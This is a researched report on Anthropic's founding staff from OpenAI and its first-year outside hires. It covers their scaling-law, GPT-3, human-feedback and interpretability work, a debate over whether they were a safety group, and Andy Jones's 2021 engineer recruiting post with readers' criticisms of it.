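The most common background among the 14 people who came from OpenAI was work on large language models. Eight of them co-wrote *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the 31-author paper that introduced GPT-3, and six of those eight had also worked on scaling laws. Far fewer had worked on human feedback or interpretability. It is hard to tell what Nicholas Joseph, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson worked on, because they are not named on OpenAI's main papers about GPT-3, scaling or human feedback.

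### Scaling laws

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, studied how many examples a model should look at before each adjustment of its parameters. The adjustment is mostly noise if this batch is small, but each extra example adds almost nothing once the batch is very large. They worked out from some simple assumptions that the balance should lie roughly where the noise in the adjustment is as large as the adjustment itself. They measured this on eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and playing the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Engineers can use the result to judge how many chips can usefully share a training run.

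McCandlish did this work as an OpenAI Fellow. Kaplan already listed OpenAI as an affiliation in December 2018, before the January 2019 start date in his career profile.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained language models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and compared their losses. When a model had plenty of text and trained for long enough, its loss followed a power law:

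L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary, and L is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.38, the same as if the model always gave the correct next token a probability of 9 per cent. With ten billion parameters the loss falls to 1.99, equivalent to a probability of 14 per cent. The second figure is a forecast, because the formula was fitted only to smaller models.

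Each doubling of a model's size cuts its loss by about 5 per cent. For the billion-parameter model, the drop is 0.12, close to the 0.1 in Dario Amodei's spoken example. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The formula cannot hold for ever, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their trends would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

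They also gave a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text. With ten times as much computing power, a developer should make the model about five times larger but use only about twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training data should instead grow at about the same rate.

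In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, which reported similar laws for images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. They added a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can remove, because real images and videos are partly unpredictable. As compute increased, the best model size grew at nearly the same rate in every domain. Size helped less with mathematics problems harder than those used in training. On these, a large model did no better than a small one that had done equally well on the training problems.

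Six of that paper's 19 authors were at Anthropic in its first year: Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Mann and Amodei. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) had four authors, Hernandez, Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, according to the references in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). All four were at Anthropic in its first year.

### Building GPT-3

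The GPT-3 paper ends with a statement of who did what. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving and used scaling laws to help decide how large the model and its dataset should be. Dario Amodei "designed and led the research".

Tom Brown and Ben Mann, with five colleagues including Amodei, built the large models, the training infrastructure and the software that splits one model across many chips. Brown and Mann also ran the pre-training experiments with Amodei and Nick Ryder. Training the largest model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about ten years on a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second.

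Mann also prepared the training data with Alec Radford. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a huge, messy copy of the web. The team used a simple classifier to score how closely each page resembled more carefully chosen text, kept mostly the high-scoring pages, and removed near-duplicates. They also tried to delete passages that appeared in the model's planned tests, but a bug made this fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues left several tests out of the paper.

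### Human feedback

The people from OpenAI brought Anthropic much less experience with human feedback. Dario Amodei co-wrote four papers on the subject from 2017 to 2020, and Brown co-wrote two.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour looked better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to this method in Atari games.

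*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

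A year later Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters much more closely. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained without human feedback.

| Year | Task | First or joint first authors | Number of authors | Authors in the founding cohort |
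|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Atari games and simulated robots | Christiano | 6 | Amodei, Brown |
| 2018 | Atari games | Ibarz | 6 | Amodei |
| 2019 | Writing style and summaries | Ziegler, Stiennon | 8 | Amodei, Brown |
| 2020 | Summaries | Ouyang, Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler | 9 | Amodei |

The four author lists contain 16 different people. Only Amodei and Brown were at Anthropic in its first year, and neither was a first author. Amodei comes last on the 2017 and 2018 papers, the usual place for a senior researcher who guided the work. Brown gave no employer on the 2017 paper, so he may not have been on OpenAI's staff at the time.

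Author order is a rough guide to who ran the experiments, but here it agrees with the 2020 paper's note that the project belonged to Reflection. Anthropic had two people who knew the method well and could build models to use it on, but apparently no one who had led the experiments. Ziegler and colleagues had released their code, and Stiennon and colleagues had released nearly 65,000 comparisons, which made this gap smaller. Experience of managing raters was harder to acquire, and the disappointing summaries of 2019 suggest that it mattered.

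### Interpretability

Chris Olah brought the "circuits" approach, which he and his colleagues set out in *Zoom In*. They started with single neurons in an image-recognition network and tried to work out what each one detects. Some, for example, respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers checked this by finding the photographs that activated such a neuron most, showing it artificial curves, and examining the strengths of its connections to earlier neurons.

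They then traced how neurons combine. One neuron that detects cars gets its input from others that detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responds most strongly when the windows are above and the wheels below. A group of connected neurons like this is called a circuit. A circuit is harder to understand when one of its neurons responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 it was also unclear how well the approach would work on language instead of images.

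For their circuits research, Olah's team spent months studying small parts of one network, work they compared to the early study of cells under a microscope. Kaplan's group took almost the opposite approach in its scaling research, measuring how the whole network performed without examining its parts. Anthropic started with experience in both methods, although Olah may have been its only interpretability researcher.

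### Policy, philosophy and operations

Jack Clark led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts, which covered fairness, broader effects and human assessments of the model. He also advised five colleagues who worked on these subjects.

One of the five was Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training. She and Girish Sastry tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. In the main experiments, 621 participants judged articles of about 200 words and found it difficult to pick out those written by the largest model. Long Ouyang of Reflection advised on the design of this work. Askell therefore filled a little of the gap in human-feedback experience, although she had collected judgements to evaluate a model, not to train one.

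Daniela Amodei, who has a degree in English literature, joined OpenAI in 2018. She managed a team there during the development of GPT-2, then moved to safety and policy. She is the only one of the 14 whose known career before Anthropic was mainly in management, though others may have done administrative work at OpenAI that isn't publicly documented.

### Why there were so many physicists

According to Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), three of the seven co-founders have doctorates. Kaplan's is in physics from Harvard, and Dario Amodei's is in biophysics. The third is probably McCandlish, who was plausibly one of Foresight's two theoretical physicists. Henighan, who is not a co-founder, was an experimental physicist and presumably has a doctorate too.

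By that count, three of the 14 had doctorates in physics, or four if biophysics is included. That is a large share for an AI company, but still a minority. VnExpress's *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026) reports that most of the co-founders studied mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering.

All four worked on scaling. Of the five cohort members who wrote the first scaling laws paper, only Brown did not come from physics or biophysics. This may be because the research suited habits physicists learn in training.

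Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They had found that a network's size mattered far more than its shape, and that they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. They hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" behind their results, a theory that derives a system's behaviour from that of its parts.

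Physicists are also used to measuring across enormous ranges. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity by ten. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured covered more than seven such steps. A researcher who tested only two or three similar models could easily miss the pattern.

A third habit is to start with a crude model and see how much it explains. McCandlish and colleagues admitted to "many unfounded assumptions" in deriving their rule for batch sizes, but used it anyway because it predicted the experimental results reasonably well. This way of working carried over from physics, rather than any particular knowledge. Kaplan's doctoral thesis, for example, was about holography, an idea from quantum gravity that has no obvious use in training a language model.

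A weakness of this explanation is that researchers had found power laws in deep learning before this group took them up. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published some in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues called that work perhaps the closest to their own. Amodei had worked at Baidu earlier, and Heewoo Jun co-wrote both the Baidu paper and the 2020 paper by Henighan and colleagues, so the idea may have reached OpenAI through people who already worked on machine learning.

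Or perhaps the physicists recruited people they knew. Amodei and Kaplan both studied physics at Stanford in the mid-2000s and held Hertz fellowships, which support doctoral students in science and engineering, so Kaplan quite likely came through an acquaintance. This explanation fits Henighan less well, since he applied to OpenAI after hearing a podcast. McCandlish came through the Fellows programme, and there seems to be no public evidence that he already knew the other two.

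The physicists were concentrated in scaling rather than spread across the cohort, which is weak evidence that friendship alone doesn't explain their presence. It is weak because a physicist who recruits friends may well put them on his own project. The most likely explanation is that Amodei's contacts brought in Kaplan, and the kind of work then attracted others with similar training.

The choice between these explanations matters less for Anthropic than it seems, because its founding physicists had already worked together at OpenAI and moved almost as a group. Their number reflects which team left, so it isn't evidence that the new company preferred physicists to other candidates.

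### Whether this was a safety group

Among people who follow AI safety, supporters have described the founders as the people who led safety and policy at OpenAI. Critics find this misleading because several of the founders also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Their jobs at OpenAI support the first description. Dario Amodei ran the safety team from 2016 to 2018 and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read list of research questions. Daniela Amodei, Clark and Olah held senior posts in safety, policy or interpretability. Foresight, one of OpenAI's safety teams, did the scaling research.

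The critics point to the group's work in its last two years at OpenAI. From 2018 Dario Amodei was director and then vice president of research, and by his own account he set OpenAI's overall research direction and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Five of the seven co-founders co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, all except Olah and Daniela Amodei, who had managed a team during GPT-2's development. Some critics go further and argue that the group made AI more dangerous by showing competitors that larger models work better and publishing much of the method.

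Defenders reply that the group scaled models for the sake of safety. Amodei told a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on, strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He also wanted OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful developers so it would have time to make its models safe before releasing them. Another argument was that someone else would soon have built such models anyway.

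Papers from the time support the first of these reasons. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from human judgements about language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Their work needed a model that could already write coherent text, and GPT-2 could. The founders therefore probably did not invent the safety argument after leaving OpenAI.

The argument is weaker for a model as large as GPT-3, which was 26 times larger than the largest model in the main human-feedback experiments of 2020. Reflection could have done its published research without it. A defender could answer that the feedback models improved with size, and that researchers need very large models to study dangerous abilities that may appear only in them. Those are reasons to build GPT-3 at some point, but the case for building it quickly depended on the argument about staying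 ahead of competitors.

The scaling laws paper offers the defenders little support. Its discussion recommends more research on spreading large models across many chips and does not mention safety. It does warn that smooth improvements in the loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do, which is useful to anyone worried about safety. Authors leave many of their motives out of technical papers, so the omission proves little about what these authors wanted.

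The evidence establishes that several founders had held senior posts in safety or policy, and that most of the cohort's known technical work from 2018 to 2020 was on making language models larger or predicting what would happen as they grew. Whether that makes them a safety group depends on whether one counts scaling as safety work. Author lists and job titles cannot show whether the founders' reasons were sincere. They also cannot show how soon another company would have built something like GPT-3, which the defenders' last argument depends on.

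## Who joined from outside OpenAI in the first year?

In June 2021, Andy Jones was the only person on AI Business's list of Anthropic staff who had not come from OpenAI, though others may already have joined without their moves being public. By the end of December, Anthropic had hired about a dozen people from elsewhere, almost as many as had come from OpenAI.

### Counting the authors

The best record of the staff at the end of the year is the author list of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), dated 22 December. This interpretability paper explains how some very small language models make their predictions. The list has 25 names and seems to have been unusually inclusive. Nanda, one of the main authors, called the paper "a team effort from everyone at Anthropic" in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.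 The paper's contribution statement credits most of the technical staff with helping to build the software that trains the company's models.

Of the 14 people known to have come from OpenAI, all but Daniela Amodei are among the 25 authors. The other 12 authors apparently came from elsewhere.

| Had worked at OpenAI (13) | Apparently had not (12) |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yuntao Bai |
| Amanda Askell | Anna Chen |
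| Tom Brown | Tom Conerly |
| Jack Clark | Nova DasSarma |
| Tom Henighan | Dawn Drain |
| Danny Hernandez | Nelson Elhage |
| Nicholas Joseph | Deep Ganguli |
| Jared Kaplan | Zac Hatfield-Dodds |
| Ben Mann | Andy Jones |
| Sam McCandlish | Jackson Kernion |
| Kamal Ndousse | Liane Lovitt |
| Chris Olah | Neel Nanda |
| Catherine Olsson | |

Five of the 12 are fairly certain to have come from outside OpenAI. AI Business stated that Jones had not worked there, and Elhage, Nanda, DasSarma and Hatfield-Dodds have all described their earlier careers without mentioning it. The other seven are in the right-hand column because they are neither on the press list nor credited on OpenAI's main papers on GPT-3, scaling laws, human feedback and circuits. This is a reasonable test, because all 13 people in the left-hand column appear in at least one of those places. But it would miss someone who had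 done other work at OpenAI and moved without press coverage, so the true number of outside hires among the authors could be slightly lower than 12.

The count also depends on who qualified as an author. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), published earlier in December, reports experiments on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. Its 22 authors are the same 13 people from OpenAI and nine outside hires. Conerly, Lovitt and Nanda are not among them. They did not necessarily join in the weeks between the two papers, since Askell and colleagues thank Lovitt for supporting their project. More likely, the two teams had different criteria for authorship. Outside hires made up 41 per cent of the authors on the first paper and 48 per cent on the second.

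### How many people worked there

Daniela Amodei, who was the company's president, is not an author of the earlier paper either, but both teams thank her. Askell and colleagues also thank Jia Yuan Loke, Taylor Rogalski and Timothy Telleen-Lawton for their support, and thank a separate group for comments on the draft. This suggests the three were on the staff, perhaps in operations, but the paper does not give their employer. The acknowledgements in the interpretability paper are less useful because they mix colleagues with outsiders such as Paul Christiano.

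Anthropic therefore had at least 26 staff in December 2021, 14 of them from OpenAI. If the three people Askell and colleagues thanked were also employees, it had at least 29.

The only overall headcount from around this time comes from Daniela Amodei, who told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic had grown from a team of seven to "about 35 people". The institute published the interview on 4 March 2022 without a recording date.

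| Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 7 or 8 | Amodei's original team of seven, plus Mann if she did not include him |
| June 2021 | At least 14 | AI Business's 12 names, plus Kaplan and Olah |
| December 2021 | At least 26 | The 25 authors, plus Daniela Amodei |
| Early 2022 | About 35 | Amodei's figure |

A fair guess is that Anthropic had a little over 30 people in January 2022, at the end of its first year. The gap between 26 and 35 is probably operations staff, who seldom write papers, and people who arrived after Christmas. Anthropic's papers from early 2022 have longer author lists, but we can't use them to separate the two groups, because a new name could belong to someone who started in January or February.

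If no one else had come from OpenAI and none of the 14 had left, about 21 of the 35, or three in five, were outside hires. So former OpenAI staff were probably a minority at Anthropic within just over a year, although they still held the top jobs.

### The engineers

At least four of the 12 had a background in software or computer systems. Nelson Elhage had the longest public record. His website lists Ksplice, Oracle (which bought Ksplice) and Stripe as earlier employers. At Ksplice he worked on a way to update the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without restarting the computer. At Stripe he was a founding member of the team behind Sorbet, a tool that finds certain errors in Ruby programs before they run. He had also done security work on Linux and on KVM, its system for running virtual machines, and presented some of it at the Black Hat security conference in 2011.

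None of those jobs was in machine learning. The closest thing on his site is a hobby program that plays the board game Tak and was for several years the top-ranked player on one website. Even so, his first work at Anthropic was interpretability research. The change of field was smaller than it looks. Elhage and colleagues compare interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read, and a systems programmer with security experience is well prepared for that kind of work.

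Elhage does not give a start date. According to the paper's contribution statement, its ideas came from conversations between him, Olsson, Nanda and Olah "over the last year". Nanda cannot have been at Anthropic for all of that time, but Elhage could have been if he was one of the earliest outside hires.

Nova DasSarma looked after the company's computing cluster with Tom Henighan. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma said she had studied information systems and classics at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, while working in its IT department. She then worked at several start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, where she had to build the systems from scratch each time.

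Some of DasSarma's most relevant experience came from unpaid projects such as Fletcher, a program that monitors conversations on the chat service Discord and alerts a human moderator when one seems about to turn nasty. The first version checked for strongly negative language and for warning signs that moderators had suggested. DasSarma then recorded which conversations had turned nasty and used the results to train a better model. Fletcher ran on her own computers, which were in people's basements and relied on home internet connections. "Andy" at Anthropic, presumably Jones, valued this as experience of running machine learning for real users.

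DasSarma had also done bioinformatics from the age of 12, helping her microbiologist parents. That work included using hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, to infer what a gene does. But she did not claim to be a machine-learning researcher, and told 80,000 Hours that many of her colleagues understood the models far better than she did.

Less is public about Jones's career before Anthropic, except that he founded Cartograph.ai. Askell and colleagues cite a 2021 paper of his on scaling laws, so he shared at least one research interest with the people from OpenAI. On his website, Jones calls himself an "engineer-researcher" who moves between projects as needed. He built much of Anthropic's early infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

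Zac Hatfield-Dodds was both an engineer and a researcher. In his profile on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, he mentions open-source software and an unfinished doctorate in computer science covering learning, testing and verification (showing that a program does what it should). He had worked at the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute in Australia, where, according to a copy of his personal website, he studied how to safely expand the use of systems such as cars and hospital equipment once they can sense and learn.

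These four careers fit Jones's description of his colleagues. In a November recruiting post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones (2021) wrote that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer "prior to joining AI safety". He was trying to recruit more engineers, so he had a reason to make their route sound open to others, but the careers of Elhage and DasSarma, at least, support his claim.

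### A recent graduate

Neel Nanda is the only one of the 12 known to have joined Anthropic at the start of his career. He writes in *About Me* that he finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020 and interned at two trading firms, Jane Street and Jump Trading. He then spent a year on three more internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, to find out whether he wanted to work on AI safety.

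After these internships, Anthropic offered him a job working on interpretability under Olah. The dates suggest he started in the second half of 2021. He left after a few months, worked independently for a while, and joined DeepMind's interpretability team in 2022.

According to a career profile by 80,000 Hours, Nanda later thought he had been right to accept the offer, but for the wrong reasons. He had given too little weight to having Olah as a mentor and to how much he enjoyed interpretability, and had worried too much about whether he wanted to do it in the long term. He was also a different kind of hire for Anthropic from Elhage. He had at most a year's experience of safety research, but his mathematical training suited the theoretical side of the interpretability work, and Olah could teach him the rest.

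### Scientists, policy and operations

The two December papers describe what the remaining seven people did at Anthropic but not their earlier work or training. Bai, Chen, Drain and Ganguli ran experiments on language models. Kernion worked on tests of the models and on finding people to talk to them. Conerly and Lovitt gave feedback on drafts.

Daniela Amodei's account suggests that some of Anthropic's hires were scientists from other fields. She told the Future of Life Institute that the company had done well by recruiting people already accomplished elsewhere, and she mentioned "recovering physicists", neuroscientists, computational biologists and people with doctorates in computer science or machine learning. She also said the staff included former academics in physics, ethics and neuroscience.

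However, the founding cohort could account for much of this variety. Kaplan was a physicist, Askell a philosopher who worked on ethics, and Dario Amodei had studied neuroscience. The computational biologists are better evidence of outside hiring, because nobody from OpenAI is known to have been one. DasSarma comes close, but her biology work was mostly a family project from her school days.

DasSarma's interview contains two more hints about physicists. She recommended notes on machine learning that Kaplan had written for physicists, and offered them as a test for software engineers who were unsure whether to apply. She also said that a colleague at Anthropic, with whom she had founded a separate computing organisation, had moved from physics to programming, but she did not say when the colleague joined. Anthropic probably hired at least one or two physicists from outside OpenAI in its first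 year, and of the named people, Bai, Chen, Drain and Ganguli are the most likely to have been scientists by training, though the papers don't establish either point.

Amodei said that Anthropic employees ran short courses for one another on subjects such as transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They taught the courses at several levels, so people from operations or policy could attend an introductory version. That would have made it less risky to hire someone with no background in the field.

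Amodei said the policy team had "like 1.5 people" and gave the same figure for the team that studied AI's effects on society. One person apparently split their time between the two, which makes three people in total. One of the three was probably Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, which would leave at most two outside hires. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic also had operations staff, but their number is unknown. The three people whom Askell and colleagues thanked may have been among them.

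### How they were found

DasSarma's route to Anthropic is the best documented. A friend of hers at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, was talking to "Andy", an Anthropic employee, about the company's research. Andy mentioned that Anthropic needed help with infrastructure, and the friend told him to talk to DasSarma. As far as the interview shows, she did not know anyone at Anthropic well.

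Other outside hires may have known the founders better, since Daniela Amodei said that most employees had worked together before. If 14 of about 35 employees came from OpenAI, at least four outside hires must also have worked with a colleague before for this to be true, which is quite possible. However, her examples were GPT-3, scaling laws and other projects by the people from OpenAI, so she was probably thinking mainly of the original team.

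Of the five outside hires whose careers are public, only Elhage has a visible link to a founder through a past employer, since he and Daniela Amodei had both worked at Stripe. Neither seems to have said whether they knew each other there or whether the link led to his job at Anthropic.

Links to effective altruism and to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, are more common:

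- Nanda considers himself part of both communities. He had discussed his career with 80,000 Hours, which introduced him to safety researchers and helped him find the internship in Oxford.
- Hatfield-Dodds helped to run the effective altruism group at the Australian National University before he moved to San Francisco.
- DasSarma read LessWrong at school, lost touch with it, and came back to the subject of AI safety after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where people around her were discussing it.

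That is three of the five, but they are a poor sample. 80,000 Hours mostly hears from people who share its concerns, and only people who use LessWrong have profiles there. An engineer with no interest in either community would leave much less public evidence of their views. Elhage's site, for example, mentions neither. Amodei said that only some of the staff identified as effective altruists, and that others cared more about the harm AI was already doing or would soon do.

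These communities clearly persuaded people that AI safety was worth working on and put them in touch with others working on it, but membership does not explain how someone got a job. 80,000 Hours published Nanda's story partly to show that its advice works, but it takes credit only for steps before Anthropic's offer. In DasSarma's case, the last step was a personal recommendation.

The third possible route was an ordinary application. Anthropic had at least one public job advert by June 2021, when AI Business quoted from it. In November Jones published his recruiting post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which would mostly have reached people already interested in AI safety. On 29 November he also sent the advert to the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning, a much broader professional group. He looked for candidates in person too, and wrote that he had a short test for engineers he met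 "out and about".

Strangers did apply to Anthropic. One reader commented under the post that the company had turned them down for a research job five minutes earlier. Many people also wanted to enter the field more generally. Another commenter quoted a message from Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, saying it had received 500 applications for a training course with 30 places. But Jones complained that too few of the people interested in safety were strong engineers.

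Location also limited who could join. When readers asked about working remotely, Jones replied that staff had to work in person, though Anthropic would sponsor visas. A reader in Ukraine and a parent who could only work part-time from home both said this ruled them out. Hatfield-Dodds was among those who could move.

None of the 12 is known to have joined by answering an advert. That may be because people rarely talk about ordinary job applications, while interviewers like to hear about chance introductions. Anyone who applied after reading Jones's post in late November would also have had only three or four weeks to be interviewed, start work and contribute to the interpretability paper. If the post brought in many people, most would have arrived in 2022.

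## What did Anthropic ask for in its 2021 recruiting?

Anthropic was advertising for staff by the start of June 2021, almost six months before Andy Jones published his recruiting post. In a job listing that AI Business quoted that month, the company said it worked "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and valued its long-term goals over "smaller and more specific puzzles". An academic could read this as a warning, because doctoral students in machine learning usually have their own research problem, while at Anthropic they would share a project with much of the company. The two papers from December 2021, with 22 and 25 authors, fit that description. Anthropic has used the same wording in much more recent adverts.

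The earliest list of openings dates from 7 July. Catherine Olsson (2021), in *Many open roles at Anthropic, please join us!*, told the Women in Machine Learning mailing list that the company was hiring for research engineering, machine-learning systems, infrastructure, societal impacts, a residency and other roles. Three of the five she named are engineering jobs. She did not mention research scientists, but Anthropic was considering applicants for a research post by November, when it rejected one of Jones's readers.

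Olsson recommended the company for its healthy management, supportive feedback and collaborative research. She also cited the number of women in technical roles and the fact that Daniela Amodei was president.

The residency's 2021 terms do not seem to be public. In a later advert, *Resident*, Anthropic offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of research with a mentor. It wanted applicants who were curious about large models, scaling laws, circuits-style interpretability and human feedback, which were also the founding cohort's subjects. If the original residency was similar, Anthropic had a programme like OpenAI Fellows within six months of incorporating.

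By November, the job titles included security engineer, infrastructure engineer and research engineer. Jones said Anthropic used these labels because the people it liked tended to describe themselves that way, but it wanted very good general software engineers, ideally with deep experience in something the team lacked. The titles are therefore a poor guide to what a new engineer would do.

### The case for engineers

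Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on 23 November 2021 and edited it later. The current version recommends Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, but Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did not exist until 2023. The original list included Cohere, a language-model company, and several early readers asked what safety work it did. The main argument has probably changed little, because commenters at the time discussed the same test, shortage and use of the word "great".

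Jones mainly argued that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, though he wrote that the company would always like more researchers and operations staff.

Like Dario Amodei, Jones thought that safety researchers could now learn from experiments on existing models. GPT-3 might already have some of the faults people feared in later systems, and fixing them in GPT-3 might help fix them in its successors. But those experiments needed a lot of custom software. Even a smaller project could have several hundred thousand lines of code, and the largest had millions. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle code on that scale before mid-2020.

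Jones was well placed to judge how much code his colleagues maintained and how hard it was to find people who could work on it. He called the inference from GPT-3 to future systems only plausible. If that inference is wrong, Anthropic would still have needed engineers to carry out its plan, but their work would have done less for safety.

One LessWrong reader doubted that such work would reduce the danger at all, since people disagreed about whether OpenAI had increased it. Another replied that it depended on how one weighed the value of research such as interpretability against any extra pressure on other labs to race.

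Jones also tried to persuade engineers that they would not be second-class staff. Traditionally, he wrote, researchers build a prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. Engineers who dislike this apply for research jobs instead, where interviewers judge them on their weaker skills. At Anthropic even a prototype needed serious engineering, so the company did not sharply separate the two jobs.

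He gave several examples. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were both engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves (graphs of a model's progress during training) and trying out changes to the model's design. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the rules that programs on different machines use to call one another. No new hire had excited his colleagues more than an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

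These anecdotes come from someone who was trying to recruit, but they are specific enough to be credible. *Shape how AI meets the world*, a recent Anthropic careers page, still tells engineers that they will do better in interviews if they apply as engineers.

### Two requirements and a list of extras

Jones named only two hard requirements, which he based on the engineers already at Anthropic. An applicant had to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. He then listed some traits that were common among his colleagues but optional:

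- experience with distributed systems, in which many machines work on one task
- experience with numerical systems, which do large amounts of calculation
- caring about AI safety and having thought about it a lot
- being comfortable reading current machine-learning papers
- expertise in a hard-to-find speciality such as security, infrastructure, data or social science

Several of the engineers had just one of these traits, or none.

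Jones did not ask for a degree, a publication record or a minimum number of years of work experience. In an undated comment on the EA Forum, however, he reported that 12 of the 24 technical staff he had surveyed had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time he wrote the comment. Computer science graduates were the largest group among the other 12, and one person had a GED, an American certificate equivalent to a high-school diploma.

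A technical staff of 24 fits a company of about 35, so the survey probably dates from around the end of the first year. If so, Anthropic must have had more physicists than public career records show. Only three or four of the people from OpenAI are known or likely to have had doctorates in physics or biophysics. That leaves at least five of the nine unidentified, and some of them were probably outside hires.

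It is less clear how much an engineer had to care about safety. Jones opened by saying Anthropic was short of "aligned" engineers, meaning people who shared its concerns, but then listed caring about safety as optional. A LessWrong reader asked whether the company would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem. The answer was yes, "though that engineer might not be interested in us". Anthropic was apparently willing to hire sceptics but expected few to apply, and few were likely to see the post on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

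### The test and its critics

Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch. He called this a substantial "pull request", the usual name for a change that a programmer submits for the code's owners to review. Readers who could not yet do this could ask whether a month or two of effort would be enough to get them to that level.

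Suppose PyTorch gives slightly wrong results when it splits a calculation over several chips. An engineer would have to reproduce the fault, trace it through a large, unfamiliar codebase, and fix it without slowing down or breaking anything else. Jones chose the test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. In his November message to the Women in Machine Learning list, he described this kind of work as "what all our research reduces to".

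Engineers he met in person also had to give him their thoughts on AI and the future. They passed if their answers were nuanced and well thought out.

One EA Forum reader objected that "great" was too vague, and that there were other ways to be a great engineer than making large changes to a machine-learning library. Jones replied that the description was broad on purpose. He and other engineers in AI safety had seriously tried to define great software engineering, but they kept focusing on details and missing the bigger picture. They wanted a level of skill that was hard to put into words, and he thought the pull-request test captured it best.

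This is a reasonable defence of the test, since a sample of work often reveals more than a list of qualities. But another reader pointed out that an engineer must know a library well to think of a useful change to it, so a very good programmer from a different field might give up on the test. The reader suggested that safety groups publish a few difficult practice problems instead, which would have given outsiders a fairer way to measure themselves.

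A reader on LessWrong criticised the question about the future at greater length, arguing that it favours people who speak well and sound thoughtful, which has little to do with writing code. Competition for staff could make the problem worse. If other technology companies are good at rejecting fluent people who cannot program, those people stay on the market and make up an unusually large share of Anthropic's applicants. An interviewer who rewards fluency would then pick the candidates other companies had rightly rejected. Applicants could also rehearse their answers, because Jones had published the question.

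Jones answered that the test was for engineers to use on themselves, "and that's as far as it goes". He declined to say more about Anthropic's interviews because the critic had explained well why he shouldn't. His answer addresses most of the objection if the real interviews tested programming directly. But in the post, Jones said he gave the test to people he met, which does not quite match his answer. Even an informal conversation can affect whom an employee encourages to apply.

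Some readers doubted that engineers were scarce. One had found that most people at effective altruism meetings in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area were software engineers. Jones gave three reasons why these engineers were not already at Anthropic: many did not know that the company needed them, few had worked on numerical or distributed systems, and Anthropic wanted only "very, very good" engineers.

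### How much machine learning an engineer had to know

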